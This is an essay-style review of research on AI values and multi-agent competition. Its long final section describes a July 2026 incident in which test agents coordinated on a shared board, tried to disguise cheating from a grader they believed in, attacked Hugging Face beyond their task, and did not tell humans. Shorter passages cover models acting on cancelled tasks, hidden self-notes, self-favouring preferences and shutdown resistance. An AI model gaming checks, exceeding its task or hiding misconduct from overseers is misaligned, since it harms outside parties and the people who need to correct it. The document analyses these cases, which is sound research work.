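In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversations with users. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended on judgement as well as facts. They had a Claude model label the values that each answer expressed or implied. If a user complained about his job and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

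The labels included 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, typically when the user wanted harmful or unethical material. A few labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were very rare, and the researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible signs that users had tricked the model into ignoring its rules.

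In the surveys that Schwartz and Bardi analysed, people ranked kindness to those close to them first. Claude's most common values are those of a good employee, such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity, and they mostly concern other people's projects. A model that held these values would be like a father who wants his daughter to win at chess because she wants to. But a model could show the same behaviour without holding them, just as a salesman who cares only about his commission can be helpful, professional and clear. When Claude supported users, it repeated one of their own values about a fifth of the time, and Huang and colleagues say more research is needed to tell whether this is proper responsiveness or flattery. They also warn that a Claude model may be inclined to find helpfulness in another Claude model's answers.

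A model's words can be a poor guide to its behavior. In Wei and colleagues' 2026 experiments on promises, one model typically acknowledged that a task had been cancelled and then did it anyway.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the choices models make, mostly in hypothetical cases. They asked 23 models which they would prefer in pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option has no real preference between the events.

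From the answers, they estimated a utility for each event, allowing for some random variation. The chance that a model picks event x over event y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an event's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the averages are 1 apart and each σ² is 0.5, the model picks the better event about 84% of the time.

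This formula fitted larger models' answers better. One test was for cycles like the one in Condorcet's voting example, where every option loses to another. With three events, two of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices are cycles, so random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued intermediate situations by their likely outcomes, as an agent with instrumental goals would. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

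Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict an event's utility from a model's internal activity alone. In large models, it worked nearly as well as the utilities they had estimated from the model's choices. This means the ranking is present in some form inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model cares about it. Similarly, a good enough brain scan of a biographer might reveal how Napoleon would have ranked his marshals, even if the biographer didn't share his preferences.

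Coherent choices are also weaker evidence of values than they may seem, because somebody who always picked the event that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that fixed sets of questions are a poor guide to how models behave elsewhere, and they doubt that a model's score on a psychological test designed for people means much. The first criticism applies to Mazeika and colleagues, but the second doesn't, because they didn't use such a test. Their method also treats a model as indifferent between two events if its answer changes whenever they are presented in a different order, when the model may instead be unstable.

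Some of the preferences they found would be alarming if they guided what a model did. They estimated the utility of N units of something, such as lives in a particular country, as

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b are numbers fitted to the model's answers. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks it outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

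The exact figures deserve some caution. On a logarithmic curve, having 2,000 lives instead of 1,000 adds no more utility than having two instead of one, which few people would accept. The exchange rate can also change with the number of lives compared. Suppose a is 1 for American lives and 1.2 for Japanese lives, and one Japanese life is worth ten American ones. Then 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 2,500 American ones, or 25 each. The unequal treatment is still worrying, but a ratio of ten to one may not describe it well.

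Mazeika and colleagues compared language models' preferences on 150 American policy proposals with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The comparison is only approximate, because another language model imitated the politicians to supply their views. The models were close together politically, which the researchers say is consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Larger models also tended to have more similar preferences overall, even when different companies had made them, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. These results suggest that a model trained on human writing can end up with the outlook of one part of humanity.

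The researchers then tried to change a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on American census data. This reduced the political bias, including on questions outside the training. But an assembly of Americans, even a real one, would not represent humanity either.

In other experiments, researchers change a model's training and see what else changes. In his talk, Carlsmith mentioned research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on bad code also made it behave worse in matters unrelated to code. He suggested that the model behaves as if it had worked out what kind of person would write such code and then acted like that person. This favours the idea that models take on human-like characters, because if they had only a loose collection of alien drives, there would be little reason to expect bad programming and bad character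 to go together. It also suggests that a model's good character may be easy to spoil.

### Values without drives

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values from text but have no drives of their own, so any drives they seem to have, whether alien or human, are illusions. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and natural selection has given it drives that help it do so. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a model that loses power does nothing to restore it.

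On this view, a model's goals come from its users. Developers and customers select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive rather than domineering. Heylighen warns that a submissive chatbot may encourage its user's delusions. But he dismisses the fear that AI systems will want to enslave or exterminate people, because he thinks the desire for control comes from competing for resources over many generations.

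Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models, because they learn facts and values together. If a user asks for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, the model will choose each step because it is plausible in human terms. He says there is no chance it will suggest using human flesh as a raw material, except perhaps because it was trained on text about Bostrom's thought experiment.

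This may be a fair description of a model that predicts only respectable prose, but models also learn from crime novels, war memoirs and propaganda. Developers then reward models for results, which can favour steps that no decent author would recommend, such as faking the answers to a test. Heylighen's two main claims are also in tension, because if human writing passes on human values, it may pass on ambition and the fear of death along with kindness.

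Heylighen's argument against single-goal superintelligence relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possibilities matter to a decision. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all. Heylighen argues that living minds cope because their many values draw attention to what is relevant. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack this filter and could never list everything that might get in its way, such as hurricanes, termites and software bugs.

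The argument shows that no mind can examine every possibility, but it doesn't show that a mind with a single goal must try to. Deep Blue, whose only goal was checkmate, beat Kasparov without examining 10⁸⁸ games because it used rules of thumb to ignore most of them. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts work only for one type of problem. But a language model, as he says himself, has a very general sense of what is relevant. A paperclip maximiser could ask one for 1,000 plausible plans and pick whichever would produce the most paperclips. The model's decency would screen out many terrible plans, but the maximiser could keep asking until one got through. It also wouldn't have to remove every possible obstacle, just as companies build factories without first listing everything that could go wrong.

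AI agents have done things no user asked for, which also raises a problem for Heylighen's claim that models have no goals beyond those their users give them. The early version of Claude Opus 4 left itself secret notes, and in July 2026 about 1,200 agents organised a message board. Heylighen could answer that the agents did these things to complete the tasks they had been given. That would save his claim about final goals but make it much less reassuring. The paperclip maximiser has no drive to survive either, but it resists being switched off because it could then make no more paperclips.

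A clearer counterexample would be a model that pursued an aim that served no task, without instructions inviting it to. The stated preferences in *Utility Engineering* hint at something like this. GPT-4o put its own wellbeing above that of many people, and larger models were more opposed to having their preferences reversed. But these models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show that present models actively resist such changes.

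Heylighen expects AI systems to remain submissive because developers select them for usefulness, whereas animals became selfish by competing to survive and reproduce. But if AI systems began to compete for computing power, and the winners made more copies of themselves, then by his own theory they would become selfish too.

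## Rival AI systems that might evolve cooperation and join into larger minds

Competition produced animals that groom their friends and risk their lives for their young, even if it also made animals selfish, as Heylighen thinks. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competing AI systems might develop similarly. In a December 2025 keynote in San Diego, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he asks whether anything like human values could survive among trillions of rival AI systems.

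Few people had a hopeful answer. David Duvenaud, one of the organisers, had said after an earlier workshop that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which human interests still counted once AI matched human abilities (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). Millidge describes his own ideas as speculative.

### One dominant AI or many rivals

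Millidge contrasts two futures, which he calls AI monotheism and AI polytheism. Under monotheism, one system becomes so much more powerful than the rest that it controls everything, and the future depends on its values. If its developers aligned it well, it acts as something like a benevolent god. Otherwise, it pursues a goal that is worthless to people, such as making paperclips. Under polytheism, many systems of roughly similar power keep competing and trading with one another.

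Whether one AI system comes to dominate or many rivals remain depends partly on timing. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge explains that to dominate, a self-improving leader must double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader with a six-month head start might complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals began the same process. Millidge leans weakly towards many rivals, but he admits that an AI system might find a way to improve without retraining, or might sabotage its competitors with a cyberattack.

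Having many rival systems would give developers a chance to learn from their mistakes. Millidge thinks that the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, a 2023 language model, without having seen an earlier version. After several years of trial and error, developers aligned it reasonably well. A single badly aligned system would also be less dangerous if the others could contain it, as societies contain criminals, but this would work only if attacking were not much easier than defending.

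People might not notice much difference between a future with one dominant AI and one with many AI systems. A reader who commented on the talk pointed out that many systems could coordinate so well that they looked like a single agent, much as humans must look to a wild animal that wanders into a town. The same reader denied that Yudkowsky had imagined only one dominant AI, pointing to his work on how separate programs could make deals.

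### How competition could produce values

The usual fear about a world of many AI systems comes from Scott Alexander, who uses "Moloch" to mean the way competition destroys whatever doesn't help anyone win. If one AI system spends a tenth of its income on people and another spends everything on copying itself, the second will grow faster. Hanson objects in *Earth A Status Report* that Alexander has no empirical or theoretical proof that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value.

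Millidge replies that human values came from this kind of competition. He also doubts that competition makes everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are a great many species. Through frequency-dependent selection, a species loses some of its advantage as it becomes common, because others gain by specialising against it.

He traces human values to competition, which rewards cooperation because a group usually beats individuals who fight one another. Groups fall apart if members can take the benefits without contributing, so those that last have ways to catch and punish cheats. Nobody can work out the consequences of every possible theft or betrayal, so people rely on rules like "do not steal" and teach them to their children. Later generations turn the rules into abstract ideals such as justice and duty. AI systems that faced the same problems might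 therefore arrive at similar values.

A standard game shows how selfish agents can come to cooperate. Two traders each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Cheating always pays better if they meet only once. But suppose that after each meeting there is a probability p that they will meet again, and that neither will ever again be honest with someone who cheated him. On average, staying honest is worth

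3/(1 − p)

while cheating at the first meeting is worth

5 + p/(1 − p)

Traders do at least as well by being honest as by cheating when p is 1/2 or more. This also depends on neither trader knowing which meeting will be the last. If they knew, both would cheat at that meeting, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating at the one before, and so on back to the first.

The game supports the first half of Millidge's argument, but its traders have no affection or sense of justice. They are honest because they expect to meet again. To get from honest behaviour to honest values, Millidge also needs to claim that agents who can't calculate everything will come to value the rules themselves.

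### What other animals show

Millidge thinks many animals have the drives that human values grew from. Affection leads them to help companions who may later help them, and play and curiosity lead them to explore. Anger makes them punish cheats. He also defends envy, because it makes individuals resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. He adds that cooperation has evolved independently many times.

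Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into values common to mammals, human powers of thought, and several thousand years of culture. They draw on affective neuroscience, which studies how brains produce emotions, and their list of basic mammalian emotions includes attachment, loss, anger, playfulness and love. They suggest that developers start an AI system with a rough version of these values and let it learn the rest by observing people. Without these values, a household robot might recognise that the family cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it.

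Mammals support Millidge's argument less than they seem to, because people and dogs inherited much of the brain machinery behind affection from a common ancestor. Their similarity is poor evidence that unrelated minds would arrive at the same values. Sarma and Hay propose that developers deliberately build mammalian values into AI systems, which would make sense even if competition never produced those values.

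Animals that evolved to be social independently are a better but less encouraging test. Ants cooperate very well, but it is hard to recognise friendship or fairness in an ant colony. The workers are mostly close relatives that do not breed, and an AI system working with copies of itself may resemble them more than it resembles a pack of wolves.

One commenter argued that evolution could have given some other tool-using species social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another comment described affection as a matter of degree. At one extreme, an animal associates a companion with food, while at the other it seeks the companion out and tries to further the companion's interests. Competition might well give AI systems the weaker kind, which would be enough for many forms of cooperation.

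### The conditions, and how AI could break them

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. The table lists the main conditions he thinks these values need and how AI systems might violate them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can restrain any one agent | One system becomes stronger than all the rest together |
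| Cheating is possible | Much of morality exists to prevent it | Systems read one another's thoughts, so cheating never succeeds |
| Agents stay separate | Trade and promises need at least two parties | Systems merge instead of trading |
| Both sides can gain | Otherwise there is no reason to cooperate | Systems with a single goal each compete for the same resources over very long periods |
| Computation is limited | Agents need simple rules | Systems calculate exactly when each betrayal would pay |

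He also lists memory, reputation and good communication, and AI systems would probably have plenty of all three. An AI system might keep a complete record of how every other system had behaved, whereas a person may get away with something he did sixty years ago because everyone has forgotten it.

Only a very large gap in power removes the need for cooperation. If one system has ten units of strength and twenty others have one each, it can beat any one of them but not all of them together. Millidge expects coalitions to matter a great deal when the gap is about this size. People could join them, but only if they had something useful to offer.

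Several of the changes in the table would destroy the values without harming cooperation. If AI systems could read one another's thoughts, they might be far more honest than people but have no use for a rule against lying. Systems that calculated whether to betray each other at every opportunity could still have something like a civilisation, as Millidge says, and might never find a betrayal worthwhile. Long lives would give single-minded rivals more time to fight over resources, but would also make a good reputation more valuable.

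This weakens the argument that AI systems that cooperate will also share human values, because the better they become at cooperating, the less they may need the moral rules that people developed because people were bad at it.

### How many minds could become one

If cooperation became easy enough, AI systems might stop being separate agents. Millidge asks why the pharaohs of ancient Egypt never conquered the world, given that each conquest should have brought them the resources for another. He answers that they had to rely on other people. A general sent abroad might decide to become pharaoh himself, and an official might keep the taxes. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without disloyal subordinates to manage, much larger agents could form.

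An agent's copies are not necessarily loyal to it. If a pharaoh's final goal is "that I rule Egypt", a perfect copy of him will want to rule Egypt himself, and may be the most dangerous general the pharaoh could appoint. Copies of a paperclip maximiser would not have this problem, because their goal does not refer to whoever holds it.

Millidge compares minds joining together to single cells evolving into bodies. A bacterium has to do nearly everything for itself, while a liver cell can leave movement and digestion to other cells. AI systems inside a larger mind could specialise in the same way. They might also join only temporarily, like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse. The roughly 1,200 AI agents that organised a message board in July 2026 were at least coordinating, but that is far from forming one mind.

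The speed of light limits how large such a mind could usefully be. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, but would take more than 16 minutes to cross a shell of machinery as wide as the Earth's orbit. Alpha Centauri is over four light years away, so a mind that wanted to settle there would have to send successors and trust them to keep its values, and would therefore face the alignment problem itself.

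The joined mind's goals would depend on which minds had joined it. Millidge thinks it is unlikely to care only about paperclips, because minds that don't want paperclips would refuse to join. A mind with broadly acceptable values would attract more members. He compares this to liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs work together, and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

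A commenter replied that an agent wanting staples might still join a paperclip mind in exchange for a small weight in the merged utility function. The weights would again depend on bargaining power, so people who entered the merger with little power would get little weight. Millidge's historical example has a similar problem, because some of those liberal societies ruled colonies whose inhabitants had no say in the terms.

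Even a mind whose members all joined willingly could have some that turned against it. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body, and Millidge expects some parts of a joined mind to start copying themselves for their own benefit. He therefore thinks of alignment as the joined mind's defence against cancer. This defence could stop rogue systems from attacking people, but it might also remove any part of the mind that wanted to protect people when the rest did not.

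Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) goes further, arguing that no mind or state can be fully unified, because every one we know of has internal divisions. This is a good reason to doubt that a joined mind would stay perfectly united, but it might not need perfect unity to function. Human bodies often last eighty years despite producing cells that could become cancerous, and states with bitter internal disputes still win wars.

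It is also unclear whether the joined mind would have a utility function. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Millidge suggests that a mind with no rivals needn't worry about this, since nobody would be left to exploit it. A commenter replied that even without an exploiter, an agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources by its own standards. The commenter seems right, so a joined mind would still have some reason to settle its members' conflicts.

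### Bringing people into the larger mind

Millidge uses the Borg from *Star Trek* as an example of machines that cooperate too much. The Borg capture people and absorb them into a joint consciousness. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, they have a use for other minds, but their victims would not see this as sharing goals. Absorption could make humans and machines one group agent while ending nearly everything the humans had wanted. It also breaks Millidge's rule that minds join only for values they can accept.

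Millidge hopes people could join on better terms. They can only talk or type, which is far too slow to keep up with AI systems that exchange their internal states directly. Brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a machine, might one day let people send and receive thoughts almost as directly. Millidge thinks this is feasible partly because brains and AI systems tend to represent the world in somewhat similar ways. He says such devices will be built, but he doesn't say when or how.

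A sceptic can reply that people do not merge with their tools by default. A violinist may feel that the bow is part of her arm, but the bow has no goals for her to share. An AI system may have goals, and a better connection to people wouldn't necessarily change them.

A direct connection might even leave people worse off. A device that can put a thought into someone's head may be able to change what she wants, and she might then approve of the joined mind for the same reason that Akon's descendants approved of the Superhappies. And if the machine parts made a thousand decisions in the time she needed for one, she could be part of the mind without having any real influence on what it did.

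One commenter was more hopeful, because people already merge their goals to some extent. A woman who loves her brother gives his happiness some weight in her decisions, and people set up firms and other institutions that combine the wishes of many members. The commenter thought people could flourish as willing members of larger minds, but disliked the comparison with bodies. A cell belongs to only one body, whereas people benefit from belonging to many overlapping groups. A worker who quarrels with her employer can turn to her family, union or church, while a member of a single joined mind might have no other group to turn to.

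Another commenter was surprised that Millidge ended with plans for integrating humans, and expected people to be dead by then. The commenter argued that people are easy to exploit because they often cooperate even when it isn't in their interest. This works well enough among humans, but it would leave them defenceless against selfish agents that could copy themselves quickly.

### Is it friendship?

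In the most detailed comment under the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the commenter distinguishes agents that cooperate because they care about a friend for the friend's own sake from those that help only to get something else. The commenter sees little difference between people who work out the benefit of helping each time and people who worked it out years ago and now help from habit. Both will betray their ally when helping no longer benefits them, although the person acting from habit may take a little longer to notice.

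People often drop useful habits. The commenter used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone recommended a better one. An AI system whose honesty was only a learned shortcut might give it up as easily. It would still have honesty as an instrumental goal while honesty was useful, but that would not amount to friendship.

Millidge can answer that evolution made people care about their friends for their own sake because such friendships were useful. Another commenter objected that this gets the order wrong, since in people friendship comes first and leads to cooperation. Both could be right, because the benefits of cooperation over many generations help to explain why humans feel friendship, even though the feeling comes first within one person's life.

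The strength of the objection depends on how an AI system acquires its cooperative habits. The objection is very strong if the system learns them in use because they help it reach other goals. If training or selection makes cooperation a final goal, it could last after it stopped being useful, as a person's affection for an old friend does. But a system that can calculate the value of each favour might compete well without such feelings, unlike our ancestors, who could not make those calculations.

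The commenter who wrote about calendars also compares Millidge's hope to a mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber suggested that an AI system would do science and make art if its goal was to find better ways of compressing the data from its senses. Yudkowsky replied that it could meet that goal far better by building devices that encrypted long strings of zeros and then revealed the key. Friendship may likewise help an AI system compete, but using every new chip to run another copy of itself may help much more.

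### Would people be included?

AI systems that came to care about one another might still not care about people. One commenter could imagine a machine society with trust, reputation and something like affection, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful to people, but the commenter called a world that contained only companies "dead". Affection between machines may also be worth much less if they have no experiences and so don't feel it.

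In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith considered the related question of whether good values have a built-in disadvantage in competition. A calculation with invented numbers shows how competition could reward cooperation and still leave people out. Three groups of AI systems start with equal resources. The loners earn a return of 100% a year and reinvest all of it. The other two groups cooperate, which raises their return to 120%, but one of these groups gives a tenth of its return to people, who contribute nothing.

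| Group | Yearly growth | Share after 10 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loners | × 2.00 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Cooperate and support people | × 2.08 | 29% | 5.7% |
| Cooperate only with one another | × 2.20 | 51% | 93.5% |

The loners do worst, as Millidge would predict, but the systems that support people also lose nearly everything to those that don't. The systems that support people would need a return of about 133% to keep up, so people would have to be useful enough to make up the difference. These figures are only an illustration, because real growth would slow as resources ran out and rivals might specialise against the winners.

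Several commenters doubted that competition reliably produces anything good. One argued that no natural force does, and linked this to what Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature. The same commenter accepted the claim in Millidge's talk that values tend to drift in strange directions without competition, but denied that this made competition any better. Another commenter pointed out that competition had produced kindness mostly among humans of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other species was not encouraging.

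In a reply that appears to be his own, Millidge mostly agrees. He says competition produced goodness in human evolution but does not always do so. He still thinks many kinds of minds may come to cooperate, but he accepts that their cooperation need not involve humans or lead to the kinds of learned values that people consider good.

After these concessions, his argument best supports joint goals among AI systems, which could make and keep commitments because each gained by doing so. AI systems might also have the same kind of self-directed goal as people, such as "that my group prosper", but groups that each have this goal can still go to war with one another. People could be partners in a joint goal as long as they had something to offer. The argument gives much less reason to expect AI systems to want people to do well for its own sake, unless developers gave them that goal from the start.

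Millidge admits he has no good answer for a world of many AI systems, but he suggests aligning as many of them as possible. Their values could differ as long as they overlap in ways that are good for people, because these systems could then band together against the rest. In the calculation above, suppose that systems that support people start with 90% of the resources and refuse to deal with any that do not. If the excluded systems earn 100% a year while the others earn 108%, their share falls from 10% to about 1.5% in fifty years. But if the excluded systems learn to cooperate with one another and earn more than 108%, they will eventually overtake the systems that support people.

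## The message board that about 1,200 AI agents organised in July 2026

Millidge's coalitions of AI systems are hypothetical, but a smaller, less orderly one formed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another. Within days they had divided up work and made rules, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

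OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

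Wijk and colleagues could not read all the material in the six days they had, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model also made up about 5% of the attackers, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. The researchers warn that their AI assistants often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

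### From a request for help to a division of labour

An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, worked out that its task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

About 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and another 19,000 asked for something. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the required data without solving the tasks. But they believed an automatic grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them spent the next few days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate.

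The agents developed their own conventions. They wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a shared resource its "owner". Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. One agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9 and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently because the main board had become too crowded, and others copied it.

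On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Agents then began signing important messages with a code that others could check. They sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Some agents became coordinators. PHASEONE10841 was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big]. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. The recipients often handed parts of the work to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

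The rules worked unevenly. One team kept a shared file that only agent B could change. When the file vanished and B didn't reply, agent D, which had a copy, asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then restored the file. B later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

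### Why agents took risks for one another

Some of the group's experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and one volunteer received permission only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it, "please honor commit." KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead, and it decided to keep its promise. The investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

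This looks like devotion to the group, but many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer to their task. A calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The experiment would produce three extra passes on average. If the agent values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should volunteer when

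3w > 0.02

so it needs to care only about 0.7% as much about another agent's task as about its own. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would need to care at least 20% as much. Volunteers who had almost nothing to lose therefore reveal little about how much they cared.

The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to try a version itself. It then estimated that this version would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of ruining its own task, and it deleted the experiment minutes before finishing. Another agent agreed to give up a very large remaining budget, but it too reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

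The agents' everyday helpfulness is better evidence that they cared about one another's tasks. They usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. No user had asked them to help one another, but training may have given them the habit. OpenAI says that in some of its settings, models can delegate work to other agents, which can communicate with one another. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

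### Why so many joined the attack

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the grading worked, rather than to steal answers. They had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

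Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Only three to six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did. Some took their concerns to the message board instead.

All this effort was based on a mistake, because OpenAI's version of the test had no grader that read the agents' records. Any agent could have passed by submitting the data that the agents had worked out how to produce in the first few hours.

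### Rules that came back as authority

The investigators describe what individual agents did, while Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, asks what the agents had made together. He calls it a case of self-transcendence, in which the members of a group create an order through their interactions, and that order then constrains them as if it came from above.

For example, an agent writes HOLD next to a file, and a few others leave the file alone. More agents copy the practice. An agent that arrives two days later finds a rule in force and treats it as a reason to wait, although nobody with special authority made it. Grinbaum compares this to a queue, which exists only because people stand in it but still obliges a latecomer to go to the back.

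He distinguishes the message board, which only stored text, from "the Board", the social order that grew up around it. Nobody designed this order. It had several different roles, survived when individual agents left, and changed what agents did. He describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He says it had authority only in the sense that agents treated its demands as reasons, and he doesn't claim that those demands were legitimate or that the agents felt loyal.

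The case of agent D supports the claim that the group was more than a collection of separate agents. To explain why D announced a countdown and waited for a veto before restoring a file, an observer has to know the group's rules as well as D's own task. The evidence on whether the group's order would have lasted is more mixed. A later wave of agents found the board after July 13 and adopted the signing scheme, but activity had dropped sharply once the eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early on July 12.

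Grinbaum also worries that blaming a rogue collective draws attention away from the people who designed and supervised the systems. His title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to sin together, so that their leader won't bear the punishment alone. The agents swore no such oath, but journalists still wrote about a "hive mind" within days.

### Was the board a group agent?

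The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a demanding standard for group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their view, any agent needs beliefs about its surroundings, goals for how those surroundings should be, and the ability to act on both. It must also be rational enough that its beliefs, goals and actions fit together most of the time. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group.

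| Condition | For the board | Against the board |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Agents stored findings that newcomers read and relied on | Rival theories existed side by side, and the group had no way to choose between them |
| Goals | For days, most activity served the aim of getting cheats past the grader | Each agent already wanted this for its own task |
| Ability to act | Hundreds of agents switched to a new project within hours | Agents could ignore an assignment or a HOLD |
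| Rationality | Agents corrected false alarms and obeyed some vetoes | Agents sometimes undid one another's work, and no common procedure settled disputes |

The board comes closest to meeting the condition about action and is furthest from meeting the one about rationality. A company's directors have a procedure for reaching a single answer, so anyone who wants to know what the company has decided can ask them. The agents had only the latest messages and whichever coordinator was active. Grinbaum likewise notes that the board had changing members, no unified way of making decisions and no way for anyone to hold it responsible.

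A further difficulty, raised in the entry on goals, is that an observer can explain a crowd's rush out of a burning theatre by each person's wish to leave, without supposing that the crowd itself wants anything. Much of the board's activity can be explained in the same way, because its members all wanted to get past the same imagined grader. A group's goals are easier to tell apart from its members' goals when the two conflict.

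### How a group can hold views its members reject

List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to show how such conflicts arise. Suppose three AI reviewers must decide whether to give a patient's records to a researcher. They agree that they should do so only if the patient has consented (P) and the research will help other patients (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
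| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but different majorities accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". To be consistent as a group, the reviewers have to overrule the majority on at least one of these. If they vote on the two reasons and follow the result, they will release the records although two of the three are against it. If they vote only on the release, they will refuse, but they won't be able to say which reason failed.

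A third requirement makes the result more extreme. Let R be "the researcher will keep the records private", and suppose the first reviewer doubts only P, the second only Q and the third only R. Every reason passes by two votes to one, so a group that followed its votes on the reasons would release the records, even though all three reviewers think this would be wrong.

A better voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every set of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. Some groups avoid the problem by giving one member the final say or by letting some questions settle others, but then the group's position depends on which member or questions are chosen as well as on what its members think.

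A collective of agents with human-like values can therefore hold positions that none of its members would hold. Even if developers gave each agent decent values, they would still have to check how the agents made decisions together.

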